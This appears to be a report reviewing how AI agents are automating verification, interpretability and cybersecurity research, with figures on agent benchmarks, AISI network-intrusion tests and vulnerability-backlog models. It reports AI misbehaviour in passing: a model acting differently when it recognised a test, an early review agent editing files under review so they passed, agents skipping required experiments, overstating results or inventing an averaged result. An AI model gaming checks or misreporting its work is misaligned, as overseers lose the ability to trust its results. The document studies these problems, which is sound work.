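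These measurements require physical work in a field that otherwise needs only computers. An agent might write the controller and its proof in an afternoon, but a study of patients could take months, which limits how much automation can speed up the whole project (Amdahl's law). The delay is smaller where engineers already have well-tested models, as they do for many aircraft and electrical circuits. It is likely to be greatest for questions such as whether a new molecule could harm people, because biologists can't yet predict that reliably without experiments. For the next few years, guaranteed safe AI therefore seems most promising for systems that people have already measured well, and for limits on what an agent can do inside a computer.

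### Replacing the old code

In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor says verification is rare because tools are missing, costs are high and nobody may adopt the result. Agents are reducing the costs, and they may help to build tools for old languages such as COBOL. Verified code has to be in use before it protects anyone, though, and adoption depends more on the people who run the software than on agents.

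People often have good reasons to hesitate before replacing existing software with a verified version. The verified version of zlib crashed on an archive with a false size, whereas the ordinary unzip program checks the size first and handles the file safely. A replacement can therefore be better in every property its developers proved but worse in others. Other programs may also depend on behavior of the old code that no specification mentions.

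Anthropic's method avoids some of these problems because the agents repair existing libraries instead of writing new ones. Maintainers can review a small change more easily than a new library, and other programs can keep using the library as before. The Google team behind zerocopy, a Rust library, is trying to make proofs part of normal programming. According to the Lean slides, its developers write specifications in comments beside their code, so anyone who later changes a function can see what it must guarantee.

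The security company Galois is more optimistic. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes verification cheap, security may no longer depend on racing to fix the next flaw. This is plausible for properties that a specification covers, once the verified code is in use. But system owners have to install that code like any other update, and many already have a backlog of fixes to install.

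AI is producing a great deal of new software, which has no old version to replace. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to a human programmer's. For software already in use, astrangeattractor considers it a lower-risk investment to verify widely used codebases of fewer than 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified versions adopted.

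## Interpretability

Researchers can't yet prove that a model won't deceive people, so interpretability researchers look for evidence inside the model by recording what its parts do and interfering with them. These experiments need only computers, and AI agents can already run many of them. It is much harder to tell whether the resulting explanation of the model's behavior is correct and complete.

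### A typical experiment

A researcher records a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and then proposes what one part of the model does. To test this, the researcher changes that part's output and checks whether the model's behavior changes as predicted.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that ran such an experiment on Pythia-1B, a small language model. The model read, for example, that James thinks antibiotics cure malaria, and then had to say either what James thinks or what is true. The agents ranked the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones, by importance for each kind of question. One head seemed to matter mainly for reporting other people's beliefs. When the agents set its output to zero, accuracy on those questions fell from 86% to 34%, but the model still answered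 71% of the questions about reality correctly. Switching off random heads had little effect, so the drop was not just due to general damage.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A circuit is a group of a model's parts that together produce a behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a simple circuit that continues repeated phrases. Suppose a text mentions Marlow Finch and later reaches the word "Marlow" again. At the first mention, one attention head marks "Finch" as following "Marlow". At the second "Marlow", another head finds the word marked this way and makes "Finch" more likely as the next word. When researchers disable heads of this second type in a small model, the model gets worse at using patterns from earlier in the text.

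Individual neurons are often harder to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of more specific patterns, which researchers call features:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model and b is a constant. Each d is a list of numbers giving a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength in the current text. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce h accurately while keeping almost all the z values at zero. Ideally, one feature is then active only in texts about cats and another only in Portuguese texts.

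Researchers can test whether a feature affects behavior by steering, which means adding the feature's direction d to the activations h while the model is writing. The activations become h + αd, where α sets the strength. If the feature represents Portuguese, the model should then answer in Portuguese. Steering can also make safety tests more informative. Barez and colleagues cite work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it recognized a test. Anthropic's researchers found a direction related to this recognition and suppressed it to see how the model would behave otherwise.

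### The case for large gains

*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents". Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers have already built tools for the standard ones. Researchers can also check whether a causal claim is true by intervening on the model.

Automation could save a lot of human work here, because explaining a single circuit has usually taken several researchers a long time. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that proposes three to five hypotheses about a part of a circuit, runs experiments to compare them and repeats the process. It reached a conclusion about each part after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls.

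Researchers also use large language models to label neurons and features. In a method from 2023, one model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "Python code that reads files". Another model uses the description to predict the feature's activity in new texts, and a program compares the predictions with the measured activity. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use agents to revise the descriptions. An agent proposes competing descriptions and writes texts for which they lead to different predictions. On Google's Gemma 2 models, this produced better descriptions than a single attempt. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando expect the method to improve as language models get better at inventing hypotheses and tests.

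### What agents achieve

#### Finding features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Yuqiao Tan, He et al., 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, including cats, Portuguese and job postings. For each concept, the agents had to search 131,072 features of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that represented it best. They could write their own texts and see how active each feature was in them. The benchmark compared their choices with features that experts had selected.

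The best agent almost matched the experts at separating texts that express a concept from similar texts that don't, scoring 92.9 out of 100 against their 98.9. These scores mean, roughly, that the agent's features were more active in the text that expressed the concept in 96% of random pairs, compared with 99% for the experts' features.

The agents did much worse at steering. The best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. On a scale from 0 to 4, this means steering made the output about 1.3 points more relevant to the concept with the agent's features and 2.3 points with the experts'. But before submitting a feature, the agents could only measure its activity, not try steering with it, while some of the experts' features came from a public collection of features for steering. The gap may therefore be due more to missing feedback than to the agents' ability.

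Some agents designed clever tests. Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activity of 33 in sentences about cats, but rejected it because its activity reached 44 on the phrase "copycat killer", which showed that it was detecting the letters "cat" rather than the animal. Yet the same model submitted a feature for Portuguese that was more active in its own English control text (4.5) than in the Portuguese original (3.8), and steering with this feature produced no Portuguese. The agent had run the right experiment but misread the result, a mistake that a simple program could have caught.

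#### Explaining circuits

To test agents on circuits, researchers need to know the right answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small models that other researchers had trained to follow short programs, such as one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x's. The program reveals what each part of the circuit does. Given the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs, the agents had to assign each of the 163 parts to one of five types and explain what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues also tested three of the four agents on a circuit that the much larger Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

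| Model behind the agent | Parts assigned to the right type | Circuits with the right overall explanation | Code runs without errors | Parts explained correctly in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

Gemini gave the best overall explanations of the small models but did worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals that only accompany the answer for signals that cause it. This result comes from only ten parts of one circuit, which is not much evidence, but it is a reason for caution about scores on small artificial models.

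The three strongest models usually proposed hypotheses that fit their observations, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing these steps. It intervened on the model in only 15 tasks, just observed the activations in 12, and guessed the answer from the examples without loading the model in the other four. Its overall explanations were still correct as often as those of the Claude agent that had to test its hypotheses. A benchmark that scores only final answers can therefore reward an agent that skips the experiments.

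#### Running whole studies

Wang and colleagues asked their system to test claims from 16 recent interpretability papers without access to the papers or their code. Human experts scored how reliably the system worked, not whether it confirmed the claims. It averaged 83% for designing experiments, 87% for using data and analyzing results, and 92% for carrying out the experiments. It scored lower on safety topics, at 67%, but still well above Claude Code's 48%. The safety score can't be based on many cases, because the 16 papers covered nine topics. The system can run on its own, but Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success.

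### When agreement with experts misleads

Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human researchers. The agent looked competitive, but they found several reasons to distrust this result.

The agent may have remembered some answers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, about a well-known circuit in GPT-2, and it listed the attention heads and their roles without running anything. During the experiments, the agent never mentioned that it recognized the circuit. To see how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy dropped sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it did use the evidence. It is less clear whether the agent did so well with less noise because it remembered the answers or because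 it picked out the real pattern.

An agent can also guess the explanation, because interpretability researchers have studied only a few behaviors in this much detail and each has a limited number of plausible explanations. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude proposed a mechanism close to the published one without running any experiments.

The published answers may also be incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that reported the exceptions could lose points for differing from the published answer, even though its description was more accurate.

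Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one attempt. Claude scored about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did see gains from repeated testing, but they were explaining single features and didn't score their agent by agreement with published circuits. So the two results are compatible, and agreement with published work may be a poor way to detect the value of more careful research.

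#### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swap the weights that determine which tokens the two heads attend to and, separately, the weights that determine what the heads copy. They use the average change in the model's predictions as the distance between the heads.

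The agent has sorted the heads into groups that supposedly do the same job. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group, and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

which is close to 1 if the head fits its own group much better than any other and negative if it fits another group better. The average over all heads is the score for the grouping.

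On five circuits, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, better than the random groupings but usually worse than the published ones. On four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher tended to agree more with the published ones, which suggests the test measures something real.

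The test doesn't measure whether the agent has described a group correctly, so an agent could put the right heads together and be wrong about what they do. It also doesn't rule out memory, because an agent that recited a published grouping would get the same score as the experts. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a first step. Its main advantage is that a program can run it on circuits that nobody has explained yet, for which the agent has no published grouping to recite.

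### Agents that check research

By late 2025, Chenhao Tan thought that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing them and deciding which to trust. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which Tan co-wrote, introduces MechEvalAgent, which examines a study's code and data as well as its text. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, reruns the code and tests whether the findings hold for new examples or models.

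MechEvalAgent was tested on 30 pieces of research, 20 by agents and ten by people. For each piece, MechEvalAgent and a human expert went through the same checklist, and they agreed on more than 80% of the items. The experts found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. When MechEvalAgent couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average, so a convincing paper was a poor guide to whether the research was sound.

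In one study, an agent claimed strong support for its hypothesis even though its proposed circuit scored −4.2% relative to the full model in the agent's own test. Another agent calculated an important number from only the first 20 examples without saying so. It got 0.66, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72 using all the data. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, although many of these were ordinary programming faults, such as missing packages.

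The 51 extra issues are probably not all real mistakes. MechEvalAgent examined each project three times and failed an item if any run rejected it. It also counted repeated blocks of code as failures, which the experts often didn't. The experts rated its judgments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the researchers who built it, and only one of them reviewed each project. The 20 failures it missed included an invented result, in which an agent reported a neuron's effect on one translation task as an average over all tasks.

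Reviewing a project took the experts 2.2 hours on average. At that rate, one person can check about 18 studies in a 40-hour week, far fewer than a group of agents could produce. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for a study by an agent and about an hour for one by humans. But people still have to judge whether the checker is reliable, and Tan admits that nobody knows how to do this yet. Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files under review to make them pass, so the team had to restrict its access.

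### Access to models and computing power

The experiments on agents described above used models with publicly available weights, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Outside researchers can send prompts to a company's private model, but they can't read or change its activations. Better agents don't remove this limit, so an outside group could automate all its work and still not know whether its findings apply to the most capable models.

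Even public weights may not be enough to study how a mechanism develops. Researchers also need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and Barez and colleagues note that these are hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues chose Pythia and another open model, OLMo, because their developers had released checkpoints. The checkpoints showed that Pythia-1B learned to report other people's beliefs within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, but learned more slowly to keep those beliefs from affecting its answers about reality.

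Computing power limits some experiments much more than others. Searching an existing set of features, such as those Google has published for Gemma 2, takes little computing power, but creating new tools can take a lot. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that help researchers trace circuits, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion weights. They consider the same analysis intractable for the largest models. If training takes 3,000 GPU-hours, a group with 100 GPUs has to wait 30 hours to test each new design, however quickly an agent invents it. AI companies have both the private weights and the most chips, so they are likely to gain more from automated interpretability than universities or independent reviewers.

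### Early automation without a settled standard

Agents already do many of the field's standard experiments, and the cost of each attempt is often low. This supports the view that interpretability will be among the first kinds of safety research that AI automates. Developers could go further and train agents to produce useful explanations, if they had a good score to train on. One candidate that Barez and colleagues describe is

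usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

where people try to predict what a model will do in new situations. If an AI model made the predictions instead, a program could calculate the score thousands of times a day.

The main objection is that researchers haven't agreed on what a good explanation is. Barez and colleagues find no widely accepted benchmarks, and they leave open whether an explanation of a network can be objectively right. They propose five criteria: whether the explanation identifies the right parts of the network, how much of the behavior it covers, whether it still holds after small changes to the method, whether those parts cause the behavior, and whether people can use it. An explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. For instance, a circuit might reproduce a behavior on every test example while the model has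 a second circuit that takes over in unusual cases.

Even careful explanations of small networks have turned out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, which are mathematical calculations such as combining rotations. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both. An agent that stopped when its explanation passed the 2023 tests would have been left with an incomplete explanation.

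How much researchers need to agree on what counts as an explanation depends on what people want to use it for. They don't need to agree to build a detector for a known problem, such as a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers. They can train models with and without the behavior and count how often the detector is right. Because this check is automatic, agents could improve such detectors quickly. The detectors might still fail on a model that developed the behavior without being deliberately trained to.

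Showing that a model has no harmful mechanism is harder. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Agents could examine more of the model, but someone would still have to make fuzzy judgments about which parts matter and whether a harmless-looking feature contributes to deception. It is also uncertain how much agents benefit today from access to a model's internals. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which current tools for reading activations gave agents no clear advantage over testing the model's behavior.

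The field is therefore likely to see large early gains in detectors and in tests of specific claims, but much smaller ones in showing that a whole model is safe. For now, Barez and colleagues want researchers to state what they examined. For example, a team might report that it found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of importance scores, and make no claim about the other parts.

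## Cybersecurity research

Security researchers find it easier to show that a flaw exists than to rule one out, just as interpretability researchers do with harmful mechanisms. One working demonstration is enough to prove that a program has a flaw, but the program may still have one after any number of failed attempts to find it. Agents now find flaws quickly and cheaply, but repairs take longer because they often depend on busy maintainers, cautious owners and old equipment.

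### From discovery to an installed repair

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids, such as reveal private files. After someone discovers a flaw, four more steps are needed before users are safe. Those steps depend heavily on maintainers, the people responsible for the software, who are often volunteers.

| Step | Work on a computer | What else the step can depend on |
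|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Reading code and running tests | Usually nothing, though some devices need hands-on testing |
| Confirmation | Reproducing the problem and judging how serious it is | A maintainer's time and knowledge of how people use the software |
| Fix | Changing the code and checking that everything else still works | A maintainer's approval, and sometimes a physical device for testing |
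| Release | Building and publishing the update | Coordination with other companies that ship the same code |
| Installation | Downloading the update and restarting | The owner's consent, planned downtime, and sometimes a technician or new equipment |

For a web browser, all five steps can take just a few days, because most browsers update themselves. They can take longer for a controller that opens valves at a water plant, because the operator may want to try the update on a spare controller first and then wait for a planned shutdown to install it.

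Suppose it takes 12 weeks to find, confirm and fix a flaw in either a web browser or a water plant's controller. Releasing and installing the fix takes one more week for the browser and 24 more for the controller. If agents did the first 12 weeks' work instantly, the browser's users would be protected from the flaw 13 times as fast, but the water plant only 1.5 times as fast.

### Why finding flaws automates well

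An agent that suspects a flaw in a program can test for it on a private copy. If the agent claims that outsiders can read a protected file, a script can run the agent's demonstration and check whether it reveals the file. The agent can repeat this thousands of times without waiting for anyone. People can trust the result without trusting the agent, as they can with a machine-checked proof. They may still have to judge how much the flaw matters, since some flaws appear only under conditions that no real user would meet.

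No check this easy to run can show that a system is safe. Even if one agent fails to break into it 10,000 times, a better agent may succeed. A formal proof gives stronger evidence, but only for the properties and code it covers.

Expert review isn't enough either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had experts review its design. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. Two newer OpenAI models then broke in on every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

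Laws that rely on a one-time check have a similar problem. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, manufacturers have to assess a digital product's risks and avoid selling it with known exploitable flaws. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that agents undermine this requirement, because a flaw unknown on the day of sale may be easy to find a week later. He wants agents to test and defend products continuously. His company builds such agents, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The law also requires manufacturers to keep handling flaws after the sale, but that helps only if they act quickly enough.

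### How good agents have become

AISI built a weak route into each of its earlier test networks for models to find. Zero Energy had none, so the models had to find a way in that its builders didn't know about. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, without human help. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its test networks.

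Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which the test differed from a real attack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit such work.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login details.
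- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

The result is therefore good evidence that agents can find unplanned routes through a well-built network once they have some internal access. It provides little evidence about whether they could get that access from outside or avoid a competent security team.

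The models improved quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", a test involving industrial equipment, although AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, not the industrial ones. AISI later reported that a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

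AISI also estimates the longest task that agents can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This raises the implied growth from just under threefold to almost sixfold a year.

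Agents still often fail on real products. The security company Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite".

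### The factoring records

Attacks on RSA encryption are especially well suited to automatic checking. Each RSA key includes a large public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the key. A program can check a proposed answer with a single multiplication.

In September 2026, the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number was broken twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record had been 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, so the gain seems to have come from good engineering rather than new mathematics.

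Weis said that many organizations with large collections of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. By the standard estimate for the best known factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit number, a common size today, takes tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit one. The records therefore matter mainly to owners of old systems with short keys. An agent can help find those keys, but if a key is built into a device, someone has to replace the device.

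### Repairs made with AI

Defenders use the same abilities to repair software before attackers find its flaws. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, automated systems identified 86% of the flaws the organizers had planted. According to Mayoral-Vilches, they also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws in 54 million lines of code, at about $152 per task.

Large software makers now fix flaws at record rates. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that one version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand that month, according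 to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

Repairs go more slowly when the people who find the flaws don't control the software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%. Some of the reports may have been recent, and the ledger may omit some repairs, but a few missing entries would not explain a gap this large.

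#### The few flaws that attackers use

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, which would be roughly 1,400. If maintainers could predict which flaws attackers would use, they could fix those first and leave most of the others for later.

Defenders can't reliably tell which flaws attackers will exploit. Mayoral-Vilches finds that the usual scores for severity and likelihood of attack are becoming worse at predicting this. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed about the same while the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has probably doubled too.

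Maintainers also have less time to fix flaws than they used to. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 cases in which someone wrote an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The median time from the flaw's publication to the exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Most of this fall came before AI agents were much good at the work, so AI can't be the main cause. The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited.

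A large increase in attacks seems to have come after the increase in patches. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 software makers were already issuing record numbers of patches, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which exploited new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. This suggests that, for now, late installation of patches and neglect of basic precautions do more damage than newly discovered flaws.

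### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Remediation means confirming a flaw, fixing it and distributing the fix. If maintainers receive 100 valid reports a week and can fix 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week. If agents quadruple the reports and nobody adds capacity, it grows by 400 − 80 = 320 a week. After a year, 16,640 flaws are waiting instead of 1,040. If maintainers fix them in order of arrival, the next report waits four years instead of 13 weeks.

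If agents also quadruple the repairs, each week maintainers fix 320 and the backlog grows by 80. The wait after a year is then 13 weeks, the same as without AI. But attackers can do more in 13 weeks with agents than without them.

#### A limited supply of hidden flaws

This simple queue assumes that agents can go on finding 400 flaws a week forever. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, instead models a pool of hidden flaws, which shrinks as people find them and grows as programmers write new code. In his model,

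valid reports per week = θ × k × λ × U

where U is the number of hidden flaws, λ is the fraction that people would find each week without AI, k is how many times faster AI makes discovery, and θ is the fraction of findings that are worth fixing.

Suppose a company's software has 10,000 hidden flaws, all worth fixing. Each week, people find 1% of the remaining flaws and programmers add 50 new ones. Reports start at 100 a week. With agents, they start at 400 and then fall toward 50, because in the long run nobody can find flaws faster than programmers create them. If the company can fix 80 a week, its backlog peaks at about 6,200 after 14 months and disappears after about five and a half years. Without agents, the backlog would have peaked at about 470. Faster discovery causes a long overload, but it is temporary if the company can fix flaws faster than it creates them.

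#### How faster discovery can make systems less safe

Faghani includes two ways in which the overload does harm. One is worse triage, the work of deciding which reports to handle first. If L is the number of reports divided by the number that staff can properly assess, then for L above 1

triage quality = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

where γ sets how sensitive triage is to overload. If γ is 1 and staff receive four times as many reports as they can assess, quality falls to one quarter. The model then treats each waiting flaw as four times as dangerous, because urgent repairs get stuck behind trivial ones.

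The other is that attackers may write exploits faster. Suppose a repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, so users are exposed for 10 days. If AI makes attackers four times as fast, the exploit takes 5 days and users are exposed for 25 days.

Faghani simulated 260 connected systems and found that faster discovery increased the risk in every type of network he tried. He then tested two remedies in a network with a few highly connected hubs, where AI had made discovery eight times as fast. Doubling repair capacity brought the final risk score to 0.66. Separating the systems, so that an intrusion spread 60% less easily, brought it only to 0.83. Doing both brought it to 0.62. Faghani writes in his summary that separation can work better than faster repair in such networks, but faster repair worked better in this test.

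The model also probably exaggerates the danger of discovering flaws. In the model, a hidden flaw poses no risk until defenders find it, but real attackers look for hidden flaws too. The agents in the company example only move flaws from the hidden pool to the backlog, so they never increase the total number of unrepaired flaws. Discovery makes the company less safe only if that move helps attackers, for instance through leaked reports, or if the overload leads staff to repair the wrong flaws first.

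#### Equal speed-ups for both sides

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat every flaw as a race between a repair and an attack. They compared three cases, with all numbers per unit of time:

| Case | Flaws that appear | Repair capacity | Flaws that attackers exploit | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 41% |
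| AI makes both sides four times as fast | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 41% |
| AI helps only attackers | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 66% |

Even when both sides gain equally, four times as many attacks succeed. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, so the increase comes entirely from the assumption that flaws appear four times as fast. That may be true for a few years while agents work through the stock of old flaws. After that, it will be true only if programmers also create flaws four times as fast, which is possible if they use AI to write much more code.

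In this model, spare repair capacity greatly reduces the number of flaws that attackers exploit. In an example with 100 new flaws per unit of time, attackers exploit 6.79 when repair capacity is also 100, but only 0.29 when it is 200. A team that can just keep up on average falls behind whenever many reports arrive together.

Yun and colleagues also examined more than 4,000 real flaws in 260 open-source projects. Repair times were heavy-tailed, with extremely long delays fairly common, and reports arrived in bursts. In a simulation based on these data, a learning algorithm that moved repair effort to the busiest periods cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% on the same total budget. The simulation treated all flaws as equally important, and real maintainers can't always shift work from one month to another. Still, the result suggests that better scheduling could remove much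 of the backlog without more staff.

#### When attackers attract more attackers

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, count repeated attacks on the same flaw. In their main model, each attacker who uses a flaw draws in others, so the number of attackers can grow exponentially until someone repairs it. The expected number of attacks per flaw is finite only if

κ < δ and κ < μ − γ

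κ is the attackers' growth rate, δ is the rate at which defenders discover a given flaw, μ is the rate at which they can repair flaws, and γ is the rate at which new flaws appear (not Faghani's γ). Spare repair capacity is μ − γ. If either condition fails, a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attacks that the average is infinite. Since the number of real attackers is finite, an infinite average means in practice that rare, long delays cause most of the damage. In a second model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite.

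Equal improvements on both sides can break the condition. Suppose each attacker attracts three more per month and attackers leave at a rate of two per month, so κ is 3 − 2 = 1. Defenders who discover flaws at a rate of 2 stay ahead. If AI doubles the rates of attraction and discovery but attackers leave at the same rate, κ rises to 6 − 2 = 4. The discovery rate also rises to 4, so the defenders no longer stay ahead.

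Cosandal and colleagues show that defenders with a fixed total budget do best when their discovery rate equals their spare repair capacity. If agents have made discovery much faster than repair, the next dollar should therefore go to repair. Faghani's simulation also supports spending on repair capacity. Neither model includes the cost of persuading owners to install an update.

### Contests between attacking and defending agents

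In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested agents on both attack and defense in 23 "capture the flag" (CTF) hacking competitions. Teams of agents tried to break into their opponents' machines while repairing their own.

| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack: gaining initial access | 28.3% |
| Defense: repairing a flaw | 54.3% |
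| Defense: repairing a flaw and keeping the service running | 23.9% |
| Defense: keeping the service running and preventing every intrusion | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when any repair counted as a success. The difference was not statistically significant when defenders also had to keep the service running, or under the strictest definition of success. With only 23 contests, even a fairly large advantage for either side could have gone undetected.

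In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches summarizes this work by saying that defending agents "out-patch attackers", but that is true only under the loosest definition. A hospital can't count a repair that shuts down its patient records as a success, and a single intrusion may be enough to expose those records. The stricter definitions are closer to what most owners need.

The contests also left out several slow steps in fixing real vulnerabilities. The agents could change their own machines immediately, without asking a maintainer, coordinating a release or waiting for a planned shutdown. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, and a new round might favor either side, but defenders outside a contest would still have to get their repairs approved and installed.

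## Biosecurity research and the wet lab

Security researchers can test a repair on a copy of the program within minutes, so most of their delays come later, while they wait for maintainers and owners to act. Biosecurity researchers often have to wait for the experiment itself, because they can't copy a patient or run a dish of cells at a thousand times its natural speed.

### Protective work on and off the computer

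Agents can do some biosecurity work almost entirely on a computer, but most projects also need physical steps.

| Protective work | What agents can do on a computer | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Write and test the software that flags dangerous orders | Companies that adopt the software and follow up on its warnings |
| Detecting outbreaks | Search genetic data for anything that is spreading unusually fast | People who collect and sequence samples from patients or wastewater |
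| Antibodies and other drugs | Propose molecules and predict how well they attach to a target | Tests in cells, animals and people, then manufacture |
| Vaccines | Choose which part of a virus to show the immune system | Tests in animals and people, manufacture and vaccination |
| Cleaning indoor air | Simulate airflow and design filters | Manufacture, installation and maintenance |
| Protective masks | Design shapes that fit more faces | Fit tests on people, manufacture and storage |

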